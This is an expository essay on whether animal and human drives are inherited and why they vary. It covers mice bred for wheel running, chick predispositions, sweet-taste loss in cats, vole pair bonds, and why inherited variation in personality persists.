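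Repeated runs can also show how much of the result was due to chance, if there are enough of them. Most of these researchers used five runs or fewer. If two out of five runs produce prey that like the sight of predators, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying proportion is about 5% to 85%. Such a result establishes that both outcomes can happen but is only weak evidence of which is more common.

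Researchers cannot rerun the evolution of a real species, and they usually do not know the ancestral food supply, the predators or the mix of drives that selection acted on. If a simulated population evolves something that looks like an animal's drive, this is weak evidence about the animal, because different rewards can lead to similar behaviour. A monkey that stays with its group may like company or be afraid when alone, and either drive could have evolved for several reasons.

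Testing predictions about differences is more informative. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations predict that animals facing better hunters should have stronger fear, and their pitfall experiment suggests that danger alone is not enough to produce it. Darwin observed that finches on the Galápagos Islands, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people, and this fits the first prediction. But an animal can be unafraid because of what it inherited or because it has never met anything dangerous. To tell these apart, researchers have to raise animals in the same conditions and see whether their drives still differ.

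## Inherited drives in animals: breeding experiments and natural cases

Researchers can raise animals in the same conditions and choose which ones become parents. If the descendants of the chosen animals behave differently from those of animals picked at random, the two groups must have inherited something different.

Further tests are needed to find out whether the inherited difference lies in the animals' senses, reward function, learning or bodies. A change in the senses can affect behaviour just as a change in the reward function would, because it alters the reward function's input.

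### Four lines of mice that run more

In *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice*, Swallow, Carter and Garland (1998) started with 112 males and 112 females of a genetically varied laboratory strain. They mated these at random and divided the offspring into eight separate lines of ten pairs each. They selected for running in four lines and used the other four as controls.

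In each generation, about 600 young mice each spent six days alone in a cage attached to a wheel 1.12 metres around, while a computer counted the turns. A mouse's score was its average for days 5 and 6. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* (2026) explains that by then the mice have got over any fear of a new object. In the selected lines, the researchers bred from the highest-scoring male and female in each family. In the control lines, they chose one male and one female from each family at random. They never mated siblings.

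Choosing within families slows inbreeding. It also keeps selection from favoring a whole litter because of the mother's care, which might make all her pups run more, since the researchers compared each mouse only with its own siblings. The control lines were necessary because running in all the lines rose and fell from one generation to the next for environmental reasons, with low scores in late summer. The researchers therefore measured progress as the gap between the selected and control lines.

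After ten generations the gap was large:

| | Selected | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per day, females | 8,774 | 5,077 | 1.73 |
| Turns per day, males | 6,056 | 3,437 | 1.76 |
| Minutes per day with any running, females | 486 | 435 | 1.12 |
| Minutes per day with any running, males | 392 | 327 | 1.20 |
| Turns per minute, females | 17.8 | 11.1 | 1.60 |
| Turns per minute, males | 15.3 | 10.4 | 1.46 |

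The difference in minutes spent running was not statistically significant, so the selected mice covered more distance mainly by running faster. They also ran more than wild house mice that the same laboratory had tested earlier.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that of the animals they were chosen from. The response, R, is how far their offspring's average exceeds what it would have been without selection. The two are related by R = h²S, where h² is a narrower kind of heritability that counts only additive genetic variance, which comes from genes whose effects add up. Parents pass these effects on reliably. Other genetic effects depend on a particular combination of gene copies, which breaks up because each parent passes on only one copy of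 each gene.

In Swallow and colleagues' experiment, the chosen parents ran more than their siblings by an average of 0.94 standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation was about 2,050 turns a day, so S was about 1,930 turns. With an h² of 0.19, the equation predicts a gain of about 370 turns per generation (0.19 × 1,930), or about 3,700 over ten generations. The actual gap was 3,697 turns in females and 2,619 in males.

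The 0.19 is the realised heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that showed up in the offspring. Rearranging the equation gives it as R ÷ S. Swallow and colleagues plotted the accumulated response against the accumulated selection differential and took the slope, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 across the four lines.

This slope is too low for the population as a whole, because selection within families uses only the half of the additive variance that lies between siblings. Siblings' scores had a correlation of 0.246, so about three-quarters of the total variance lay within families. To correct for this, Swallow and colleagues multiplied each slope by (1 − 0.246) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 1.5, which gave an average of 0.28.

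Heritability estimated from the resemblance between parents and offspring before selection began was 0.18, while the estimate from full siblings was 0.49. Siblings resemble each other partly because they shared a mother and a cage, and partly because of gene combinations they will not pass on intact. A researcher with only the sibling figure would have expected selection to work much faster than it did.

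### Why the response stopped

From these figures Swallow and colleagues predicted that selection might approach its limit at about generation 27, when the selected mice would be running almost three times as much as controls. Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013), in *Limits to Behavioral Evolution*, analysed 31 generations and nearly 18,000 mice. The selected lines had indeed reached 2.5 to 3 times the control level, but they stopped improving sooner, at generation 20 on average:

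| Selected line | Realised heritability before the plateau | Start of plateau | Realised heritability afterwards | Turns per day above controls at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | Generation 17 | −0.01 | 6,389 |
| 6 | 0.26 | Generation 18 | 0.00 | 8,353 |
| 7 | 0.20 | Generation 21 | 0.07 | 7,047 |
| 8 | 0.14 | Generation 25 | 0.10 | 7,173 |

None of the realised heritabilities after the plateau can be distinguished from zero. The plateau is less certain in line 8 than in the others, because a straight line fitted its data about as well as a rise followed by a plateau.

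Careau and colleagues found that, after the plateau, most of the selected lines still had additive genetic variance, the inherited differences that selection acts on. The variance was lower than in the controls, but not by enough to explain the limit. There was also no clear evidence that natural selection was cancelling the breeders' work, since litter size did not fall and the best runners did not leave noticeably fewer pups than other parents. *Selective Breeding* later found no reduction in lifespan or lifetime reproductive success when pairs stayed together long term. During the first ten generations, genes that made a mouse run more also tended to reduce running in its offspring through maternal effects, but this association was no longer significant after the plateau.

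Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, crossed lines 7 and 8 of the running mice after 68 generations to try to restart progress. Small populations lose useful gene variants by chance, and since each line had probably lost different ones, a cross could recover them. This had worked for mice that other researchers bred for nest building, which passed their old limit after about eight to ten more generations of selection. The hybrid runners did better than the average of their parent lines in the first generation, but most of this advantage was gone after nine more generations of selection.

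By then, heritability for distance run was close to zero in the hybrid line and in both parent lines, except among the females of line 7. Running time was still heritable in the hybrids, at 0.15. Distance is speed multiplied by time, and in these mice genes for greater speed tended to go with genes for less time (a genetic correlation of −0.58 in the hybrids), so selection that raises one tends to lower the other. Hiramatsu and colleagues think this trade-off may explain why the limit persisted. It explains less well why the limit appeared around generation 20, when Careau and colleagues could still detect inherited differences in distance. Hiramatsu and colleagues had only one hybrid line, so chance could have affected the result.

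### Did the mice's reward change?

Ordinary rodents already find running rewarding. *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running* (2025) cites evidence that rodents come to prefer a place where they have had a wheel, learn to press a lever to use one, and can find running more rewarding than tasty food. Selection could therefore have strengthened an existing drive. But in *Motivation of House Mice Artificially Selected for High Wheel Running*, McAleer, Girard and colleagues point out that the selected mice might have a stronger motive to run, a greater physical capacity, or both.

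Hiramatsu and colleagues report that the selected mice are smaller than the controls and have larger hearts, more endurance and a higher maximum rate of oxygen use. Researchers measured endurance and oxygen use on a treadmill, which forces a mouse to run, so the results mainly reflect physical capacity rather than willingness to run. In two of the four lines, a gene variant that halves the muscle mass of the hind limbs also became more common. Those lines, 3 and 6, have the lowest and highest plateaus, so the variant does not determine where a line levels off.

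To find out whether reward changed as well, researchers gave the mice drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, summarize the results:

| Drug | Effect on running in control mice | Effect on running in selected mice |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, methylphenidate and GBR 12909, which block the reuptake of dopamine | None, or an increase | Decrease |
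| Apomorphine, which imitates dopamine | Decrease | Decrease, but only at a higher dose |
| SCH 23390, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor | Decrease | Decrease, but only at a higher dose |
| Drugs that act on serotonin or opioid signals | No difference between the two groups | No difference between the two groups |

The last row shows that the selected mice were not simply more or less sensitive to drugs in general. *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity* (Rhodes, Gammie and Garland, 2005) concluded that an altered dopamine system made the selected mice more motivated to run. The direction of the change is hard to infer from the drugs, though, because apomorphine and SCH 23390 have opposite effects on dopamine receptors and both reduced running. *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior*, a review, describes the same pattern in very active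 mice, but the drugs did not affect less active ones. Dopamine also helps control movement, so a drug can change how much a mouse runs without changing its motivation to run.

Another experiment avoids this problem because the researchers measured the mice when they were not running. After six days with a wheel, the selected mice lost access to it, and activity rose in parts of their brains that respond to natural rewards and addictive drugs, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Larger hearts or better muscles do not explain this rise in brain activity.

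### Pressing a lever to run

Belke and Garland tested reward more directly by making mice work for a chance to run. In a preliminary study, 13 of 16 control mice learned to press a lever that released the wheel for 60 seconds, but only about 3 of 15 selected mice did. This was the opposite of what we would expect if the selected mice had a stronger drive to run. One possible explanation was that the selected mice were bad at connecting the lever with the wheel.

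The main experiment tested this with 16 control females and 15 selected ones from generation 41. When one press released the wheel for 30 minutes, 15 of the controls and 12 of the selected mice earned all 20 possible runs in the last session. When the researchers cut each run to 90 seconds, 15 controls still earned all 20 in the last session, but only two selected mice did. The selected mice averaged about 14 runs in the first session with the short runs, and between six and nine in each of the last five. They had evidently learned what the lever did, but a short run was not rewarding enough to keep them pressing.

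Belke and Garland suggest that selection may have changed how the value of a run depends on its length. They use an existing formula in which an activity of duration d has the value

v = c × (1 − e^(−λd))

where c is the most that the activity can be worth, and λ sets how quickly its value approaches that maximum. Suppose c is 1 for both groups, λ is 0.02 per second for controls and 0.002 for selected mice, and a press is worth making only if the run is worth more than 0.3. For a control, a run of 90 seconds is worth 0.83 and one of 30 minutes is worth almost 1, so it presses for both. For a selected mouse the values are 0.16 and 0.97, so it presses only for the long run.

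Selection acted on the total distance a mouse ran over two days, which could have raised the value of long runs and lowered the value of short ones. Belke and Garland also suggest that a selected mouse may need more time to reach the high speed it prefers, in which case the change might be partly in the body.

The experiment does not show that running had become more rewarding overall. A single press gave a mouse 30 minutes of running, and nearly every mouse earned the maximum number of runs, so the researchers could not tell which group valued a long run more. The selected mice took longer to press again after a run (179 seconds on average, against 37 for controls), and they ran no further than the controls during these sessions. Researchers could compare the strength of the drive by raising the number of presses needed for a run until each mouse gave up.

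Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *High runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet taste reward*, found that the selected mice were less strongly drawn to something sweet, so selection did not strengthen every reward. The evidence from brain activity and the lever experiments fits a change in how rewarding the mice find running, alongside the changes in their bodies, but no single test isolates the reward function.

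### What newly hatched chicks approach

Researchers can test a chick's drives before it has had any relevant experience. A young chick soon learns to recognise and follow the first suitable object it sees, usually its mother, but it already prefers to look at some things over others. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* calls such preferences early social predispositions, meaning unlearned tendencies to approach things with features typical of living creatures. These tendencies may also help the chick learn, because approaching a hen lets it see more of her during the period when it learns what its companions look like.

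*Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* describes the usual test. The day after hatching, the researchers put a chick in a running wheel in the middle of an arena 150 cm long. A stuffed hen rotates at one end, and a box with scrambled parts of a hen attached to its sides rotates at the other, both under the same kind of light. The chick can run towards either object, but the wheel keeps it in place.

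Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017), in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, compared three breeds that breeders had kept genetically separate for at least eighteen years. They raised all the chicks identically and made sure they had seen nothing relevant before the test. At first, chicks of every breed preferred the hen. Versace and colleagues suggest that the direction of this first preference may be genetically fixed. If so, its heritability would be near zero, like that of the number of arms a person has. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, found that the same three breeds also shared a short-lived preference for objects that change speed over objects that move steadily.

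The breeds began to differ a few minutes into the test with the hen, and Versace and colleagues interpret the differences as inherited. By then the chicks had been looking at both objects, so the breeds might differ in how attractive they find a hen or in how experience changes that attraction. The breeds agreed on their first choice, the only one made before the chicks had any chance to learn.

The breeds may also have differed before hatching. Valproic acid, a drug the researchers gave to embryos, weakens the preference for the hen, so conditions inside the egg can affect that preference. Hens of different breeds might lay eggs with different contents, and raising the chicks identically would not remove that difference. Cross-breeding could help separate the effects of genes from those of the egg, because chicks with the same mix of genes can come from eggs laid by either breed.

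A chick might run towards a hen by reflex, so its approach does not show that the sight of her is rewarding. Researchers could check by making the hen appear only when the chick performs an unrelated action, such as pecking a key. If the chick learns to peck the key, the sight of the hen works as a reward.

### How animals lose and regain a taste

The clearest natural cases involve the senses. In the simplest reward function for sugar,

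reward = w × sweetness

w is how much the animal likes sweetness, and the sweetness signal comes from its taste buds. An animal stops seeking sugar if w falls to zero or if the signal does.

Cats have lost the ability to taste sugar. *Cats and Carbohydrates*, a review, reports that cats do not distinguish between plain water and water with sucrose. The nerve that carries taste signals from a cat's tongue responds to salt, sour and bitter substances, and amino acids, the building blocks of protein, but not to sugars, so the fault lies before the brain. In mice, some variants of the sweet-receptor genes predict a low intake of sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005) followed this clue to find the cause in cats, which they report in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*. The receptor needs two proteins, which the genes Tas1r2 and Tas1r3 encode.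 In cats Tas1r3 works, but Tas1r2 is a pseudogene, a gene so damaged that it no longer produces its protein. Lions have the same defect and are equally indifferent to sugars and sweeteners.

Because no sweetness signal reaches a cat's brain, a liking for sweetness has no effect on its behaviour, and selection can neither maintain nor remove it. Cats may still have the brain circuits that make sweetness pleasant, or mutations may have degraded them. Feeding tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the cat would ignore sugar in both cases. To find out, researchers would have to stimulate the nerve cells that carried the signal in the cat's ancestors, if cats still have them.

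Several other meat-eating lineages lost the sweet receptor independently. *A Matter of Taste*, another review, identifies specialised diets as the likely cause, since a mutation that breaks the receptor does little harm to an animal that never eats fruit. Among carnivores as a whole, mutations that change the Tas1r2 protein have persisted less often than those that leave it the same, which suggests that selection has usually kept the receptor working. But ferrets and Canadian otters eat meat and still have an intact gene. They may have become specialists too recently to lose it, or the receptor may have some other use.

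Birds lost Tas1r2 after their ancestors separated from those of today's reptiles, yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* describes how hummingbirds regained the ability to taste sugar. Their amino acid receptor, which combines Tas1r3 with a related protein, Tas1r1, changed so that it detects sugars. If its signal still takes the old route to the brain, sugar would have become rewarding in the way that amino acids already were, without any change in the reward function. The change in the receptor is evidence that the sensor changed, but not that the brain's response to its signal did or didn't.

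People also inherit different taste sensors. The gene TAS2R38 encodes a receptor for certain bitter compounds and has two common variants. People with two copies of the less sensitive variant taste little or nothing in phenylthiocarbamide, a synthetic chemical that others find very bitter. The variants affect the weakest solution a person can detect, which depends on the receptor and not on how much the person minds bitterness. Two people who dislike bitterness equally may therefore react differently to the same food because they receive different signals.

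All these cases involve changes to the reward function's inputs. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, mutations could alter only the weights, since every agent had the same senses. Real animals can also evolve new likes and dislikes through changes in their senses.

### Pair bonds in voles

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, often form lasting pairs. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* lists the signs of a pair bond: the animals stay close to their partner, attack strangers, mate mostly but not only with the partner, and show distress when separated. The partner preference test, used in the laboratory, measures whether a vole chooses its partner over a stranger. Montane voles, a related species, are polygamous.

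Much of the research concerns oxytocin and vasopressin, two similar hormones that also act as signals in the brain. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* (2026) compares where prairie voles and montane voles have oxytocin receptors. Prairie voles have more of them in areas related to reward, such as the nucleus accumbens. In montane voles, the receptors are concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour. Oxytocin could therefore act on reward more in prairie voles than in montane voles. This would be a change in the reward function, because mating would bring prairie voles an extra reward that montane voles do not get.

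Experiments on prairie voles support part of this account. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026), infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this preference. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens were more affectionate towards their partners and towards unfamiliar pups. In males, blocking one type of vasopressin receptor before mating prevented both the preference for the partner and the attacks on strangers. Reducing the number of these receptors in the ventral pallidum, another reward area, also weakened the preference.

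In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues increased the number of vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, which do not normally form pair bonds. The males then preferred their partners. This shows that changing the number of receptors in one brain area can produce a preference, but not that evolution took the same route, since vole species differ in many other genes.

A later experiment casts doubt on the role of oxytocin. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* describes prairie voles that were gene-edited to have no oxytocin receptors. After a week with a mate, both males and females still preferred their partner, so the receptors are not necessary for a pair bond, at least after that much time together.

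The earlier drug experiments could still be right. An adult brain that suddenly loses a signal has no time to adjust, whereas a vole that never had the receptor may have developed another way to bond. Oxytocin and vasopressin are also similar enough that a drug meant for one system may affect the other. And a week together may be long enough for a slower process to produce the same preference. Testing voles after much shorter periods together would help check this.

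The partner preference test also cannot separate reward from learning. A vole cannot inherit a liking for one particular partner, so its preference must be a learned value, like a monkey's liking for one fig tree. Prairie voles may inherit a stronger reward from mating and contact, a better ability to connect that reward with one individual, or both. Measuring how hard a vole would work for contact with any mate, familiar or not, would come closer to measuring the reward itself.

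## Why inherited differences in drives persist

Swallow and colleagues could breed mice that ran more only because the mice they started with already had inherited differences that affected running. If selection tunes drives, the drives in a population should become nearly alike after enough generations, because animals whose drives are far from the best value should leave fewer descendants. Where differences remain, selection may be weak, mutation may keep adding new differences, or no single value may be best.

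Researchers have argued about why inherited differences in drives persist mostly by studying human personality. *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?* (Del Giudice, 2025) describes a long-running debate between adaptive and non-adaptive explanations. Personality questionnaires measure drives only indirectly, but geneticists have combined their results with the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people. Most recent work scores people on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience.

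### How fast selection uses up variation

Let z be the strength of a drive, such as a monkey's liking for exploring, and let fitness fall off on either side of a best value:

fitness = exp(−(z − best)² / 2w²)

The constant w sets the width of the peak. If the drive follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and the average monkey has the best value, a flat peak and a sharp one have these effects:

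| | Flat peak (w² = 20) | Sharp peak (w² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness 1 unit from the best value | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| Fitness 2 units from the best value | 90.5% | 60.7% |
| Loss of average fitness | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Variance removed in each generation | 4.8% | 20% |

Selection removes less of the inherited variation than the last row suggests, because some of the monkeys it removes have unusual drives for non-genetic reasons. If the heritability is 0.4, the genetic variance falls by 1.9% in the first generation under the flat peak and by 8% under the sharp one. In a population that reproduces by cloning, with no new mutations, half the genetic variance would be gone after about 50 generations under the flat peak and 12 under the sharp one. The loss is slower in animals with two parents, because part of it comes from selection favoring combinations of genes whose effects offset one another,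 and sexual reproduction breaks up these combinations.

Fifty generations is a short time in evolution, so a flat fitness peak only slows the loss of variation. Variation can persist indefinitely only if mutation replaces what selection removes.

### Weak selection

If selection on a drive is weak, animals with stronger and weaker versions of it should leave similar numbers of descendants, and separate populations should drift towards different strengths. Kanagawa and Doya's first simulations fit this, since the weights for poor and poisonous food varied much more between runs than the weight for normal food. They conclude that a single main reward leads the evolution of the reward function, and that the other rewards can diverge even if they would help survival. The simulations also drew each mutation from a distribution that occasionally produces very large changes, so only strong selection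 could hold a weight steady.

Sorg's foraging agents give a little more support, since rewards tuned in one world worked nearly as well in the other.

In people, most evidence suggests that inherited differences in drives affect fitness. Jokela and colleagues found that higher extraversion, higher openness and lower neuroticism predicted larger families in two long-term American surveys. Fieder and Huber, who summarize this work in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* (2026), note that if selection had consistently favoured these traits, they should have increased in everyone, which makes it hard to explain why some people remain withdrawn or anxious. Penke and Jokela reviewed the evidence in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (2016) and concluded that most personality traits are neither neutral nor under consistent selection in one direction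 or towards the middle. However, family size in a modern country is a doubtful guide to fitness among our ancestors, because people now use contraception.

### A steady supply of mutations

Copying errors add new gene variants in every generation, and most of those that affect fitness are harmful. Mutation-selection balance is the state in which selection removes harmful variants as fast as mutation adds them.

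Suppose that 1 in 100,000 copies of a gene mutates to a harmful form in each generation, and that carrying one harmful copy lowers fitness by 1%. The harmful form settles at a frequency equal to the mutation rate divided by the loss of fitness, 0.00001 ÷ 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. An animal has two copies of each gene, so if 1,000 such genes influence a drive, the average animal carries two harmful copies. Some animals carry none and others carry five, so they inherit different drives.

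Many harmful variants are recessive and do little unless an animal inherits two copies. If the 1% disadvantage applies only to animals with two copies, the harmful variant becomes about 30 times as common, with a frequency of about 3%. Selection can then act only on the 1 animal in 1,000 that has two copies.

Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, asked why selection had not eliminated the gene variants that predispose people to harmful conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They concluded that mutation-selection balance across many genes was the best explanation. Mayo and Leach (2006), in *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common*, accepted this conclusion but questioned whether there was a paradox, since mental disorders may be no more common than other harmful heritable disorders.

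If the theory holds for personality, rare variants should account for much of the inherited variation, because selection keeps harmful variants rare. People whose parents are related should also tend towards the less fit end of a trait, because they are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful recessive variant.

In *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (2012), Verweij, Yang and colleagues tested both predictions in more than 8,000 people, using the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger's four temperament scales. Common genetic variants with additive effects accounted for an average of 7.2% of the variation in scores, whereas studies of twins, families and adopted children estimate the total genetic share at around 30%. People with more inbred ancestry also had less socially desirable scores on three of the four scales. According to Fieder and Huber's summary, they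 were less drawn to novelty, less dependent on reward and more inclined to avoid harm. Verweij and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with mutation-selection balance.

Later estimates of the share due to common variants are mostly higher. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, found 15% for neuroticism and 21% for openness in 5,011 European adults, but no significant share for extraversion. The standard error was 8 percentage points, so the figure for neuroticism could be anything from about 0 to 31%. *SNP-based heritability estimates of the personality dimensions and polygenic prediction* reported about 10% for neuroticism in people of Han Chinese ancestry. Fieder and Huber cite an estimate of about 18% for the Big Five, and a total genetic share of about 40% from a review of more than 100,000 people. By those two figures,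 common variants would account for almost half of the inherited variation rather than a quarter, which leaves less for rare mutations to explain.

Non-additive effects, where the effect of one gene depends on others, are another candidate for the rest. In *Heritability*, Steven Byrnes argues that they account for most of the gap for personality. Fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of all pairs of genes, so they are much less alike than identical twins in traits that depend on combinations. Such variation can persist under selection because parents do not reliably pass on combinations. Verweij and colleagues also allowed for gene interactions as an alternative to rare variants.

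Fieder and Huber's own study also examined inbreeding, using data on about 7,800 people, made up of 1957 graduates of Wisconsin high schools and their siblings. They looked for long stretches of the genome where a person's two copies are identical, which usually means that both came from the same ancestor. People with more of these stretches scored lower on openness and, less consistently, on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Even the largest effect was small. Someone one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 0.042 standard deviations lower on openness, so the measure accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in openness.

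Openness was related to all five inbreeding measures that Fieder and Huber used, but these results are not independent, because all the measures come from the same genomes and two are the same quantity in different units. The statistical models adjusted for sex, birth year and ancestry, but not upbringing. Upbringing could matter because parents from a small, settled community may be more likely to share ancestors and may also raise children to prefer the familiar.

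The two Wisconsin findings agree clearly only for openness, which predicted larger families in Jokela's data and was lower in people with more inbreeding. Extraversion and neuroticism also predicted family size, but their relation to inbreeding was not significant. The inbreeding test can also miss mutations affecting a drive that is best at an intermediate level. If some harmful variants strengthen the drive and others weaken it, inbreeding makes people vary more in that drive without changing the average.

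### Environments that favour different drives

The best strength for a drive may depend on where or when an animal lives, but this does not always preserve inherited differences. Suppose bold monkeys leave 1.3 times as many young as cautious ones in forest, but only 0.8 times as many in grassland. Half of each new generation grows up in each habitat, and the survivors mix and breed together.

When bold monkeys are rare, their numbers grow relative to the cautious ones by an average factor of (1.3 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1.05 per generation. When cautious monkeys are rare, their numbers grow relative to the bold ones by an average factor of (1/1.3 + 1/0.8) ÷ 2, or about 1.01. Each type increases when it is rare, so neither disappears, and the population settles at five bold monkeys for every cautious one.

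If the whole population instead alternates between forest-like and grassland-like conditions each generation, the bold monkeys' share changes by factors of 1.3 and 0.8 in turn. These multiply to 1.04 over two generations, so the cautious monkeys eventually die out. In simple cases like this one, differences in conditions between places can prevent the loss of inherited variation, but changes in conditions over time only delay it.

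Balancing selection is selection that keeps several variants in a population. In 2007 Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued that balancing selection through varied environments best explained inherited differences in personality. Bates (2007), in *Out of the Armchair*, objected that they relied on theory instead of empirical study and underestimated how much genetic data could reveal about our evolutionary history.

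In work cited by Fieder and Huber, Gurven and colleagues found that the relation between personality and reproductive success in a small-scale subsistence population differed between the sexes and between social and ecological conditions. Varying selection predicts such differences, which are harder to explain if the same harmful mutations lower fitness everywhere. Penke and Jokela also judged that the evidence fitted balancing selection. They suggest that people help maintain it by seeking out and building environments that suit them. For example, a person who dislikes novelty can choose a quiet job, which reduces the disadvantage of having an unusual drive.

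Fieder and Huber suggest that a trade-off of this sort could explain their own result. Wariness of strangers may once have protected people against infection and hostile groups, while openness may have helped them in safer places. Their study did not test this idea, because it compared people's genomes and personalities, not their success in different environments.

### An advantage to being rare

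Selection can also favour a drive because few others have it. Suppose solitary prey always have a fitness of 1 and prey that like company have a fitness of 1.2 − 0.4p, where p is the share of the population that likes company. Prey that like company do better while they are a minority and worse once they are a majority, perhaps because large groups use up the nearby food. The population settles at an even mix. This frequency-dependent selection can preserve different drives even when every animal lives in the same environment.

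In Kanagawa and Doya's predator simulation, one lineage of prey relied on groups and another on solitary escape. The two coexisted for roughly 145 generations before the solitary lineage overtook the other. A steady advantage of even 2% per generation would have changed the ratio between them about 18-fold in that time. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a strategy that contrasts with the majority's can be effective, which may help explain why both lineages lasted so long.

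However, in a population of about 350 prey, chance alone can take hundreds of generations to eliminate one of two equally successful lineages, so the coexistence does not require rare types to have an advantage. Kanagawa and Doya could test for such an advantage by starting some runs with 10% of prey from the grouping lineage and others with 90%. If being rare helps, both sets of runs should move towards the same mix.

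No comparable experiment is possible with people. There is therefore less evidence for frequency dependence in human personality than for varying environments, even though researchers often mention the two together.

### Differences that do not change behaviour

Some inherited differences in rewards could persist because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a planner's choices unchanged. Animals could therefore inherit rewards of very different sizes and behave alike. This is also why Singh and colleagues could limit their search for reward functions to points on a circle. Suppose a fig gives a monkey a reward of 10 and each hour of climbing gives a reward of −2. A three-hour trip for one fig is then worth 4, and a nine-hour trip for two figs is worth 2, so the monkey chooses the shorter trip. A second monkey whose rewards are twice as large values the trips at 8 and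 4 and makes the same choice. Selection cannot favour either monkey, and nobody could distinguish them by their choices.

The variation can still affect the behavior of their young, though. A child that inherits the second monkey's liking for figs (20) and the first one's dislike of climbing (2 per hour) values the short trip at 14 and the long one at 22, so it takes the long trip, although both parents would have taken the short one. A mutation that doubles only one of the rewards has the same effect. Differences in the overall size of the rewards are therefore fully hidden only while all the rewards change together.

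The size of rewards also affects some learners that do not plan perfectly. If a learner picks actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between its estimates, larger rewards make it choose the best action more consistently. If an animal's reward signal has a ceiling, as Rayo and Becker assume, scaling up every reward would make the best outcomes indistinguishable.

Reward settings can also compensate for one another. Suppose a prey animal's survival depends on the sum of its fear of predators and its liking for company, and follows the sharp peak from the table. Each drive has a variance of 1. If they vary independently, their sum has a variance of 2, and the population loses 18.4% of its average fitness. If more fearful animals usually like company less (a correlation of −0.9), the sum has a variance of only 0.2 and the loss is 2.4%, the same as under the flat peak. A researcher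 who measured only fear would find the same amount of variation in both populations and might wrongly conclude that fear hardly matters.

Kanagawa and Doya suspected this kind of compensation in the runs where prey found both company and the sight of predators rewarding. Their prey have a single parent, so a useful pair of reward weights passes to the young with only small changes. In animals with two parents, genetic reshuffling keeps breaking up such pairs unless the genes lie close together on a chromosome.

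People may show something similar. Fieder and Huber cite a study by Eaves and colleagues in which women who were high in either extraversion or neuroticism and low in the other had more children. Selection in that case acts on the combination of the two traits, so a study that relates each trait separately to family size could find little effect.

### What heritability says about selection

Strong selection for one value of a trait tends to use up genetic differences, so the most tightly specified drives may show almost no heritability, as is the case for the number of arms people have. People often mistake high heritability for a sign that genes specify a trait tightly.

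We can't infer the strength of selection from heritability alone, because heritability also depends on the supply of mutations. Take again the population that reproduces by cloning, with a non-genetic variance of 0.6. If mutation adds 0.001 to the genetic variance in each generation, heritability settles at about 0.19 under the flat peak and 0.10 under the sharp one. If mutation adds 0.0044, heritability under the sharp peak is also about 0.19. Mutations in more places can affect a drive that depends on many genes, so it could be more heritable than one that depends on fewer genes, even under equally strong selection.

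Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from inherited differences, so it does not show how large those differences are. Suppose two drives have an average strength of 100, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and a heritability of 0.67, while the other has a standard deviation of 30 and a heritability of 0.2. The inherited differences have a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the first drive and 13 in the second, so they are about 16 times as large in the drive that is much less heritable.

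Most heritability estimates for personality also come from modern Western countries, so they may not describe the populations in which selection shaped human drives. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a people in Paraguay who do not limit their family size, notes that researchers have found lower heritabilities in harsher environments for height, children's intelligence, and traits of wild animals.

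Low heritability doesn't prove that genes tightly specify a trait either. The language people grow up speaking has a heritability of about zero, yet genes do not specify it at all. To tell a fixed drive from a learned one, researchers have to remove the chance to learn, as Versace and colleagues did with newly hatched chicks. The initial preference shared by the three breeds they tested is better evidence of an inborn drive than any heritability estimate.

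## Whether inherited differences in human values are differences in reward

Twin studies find that some of the differences in adults' values and personalities are associated with genetic differences. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values, meaning abstract goals such as caring for others or getting ahead. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the environment that family members share generally mattered less. Estimates also depend on the method. For personality, the meta-analysis *Heritability of personality* gives 47% from twin studies but 22% from family and adoption studies, perhaps partly because of non-additive genetic effects.

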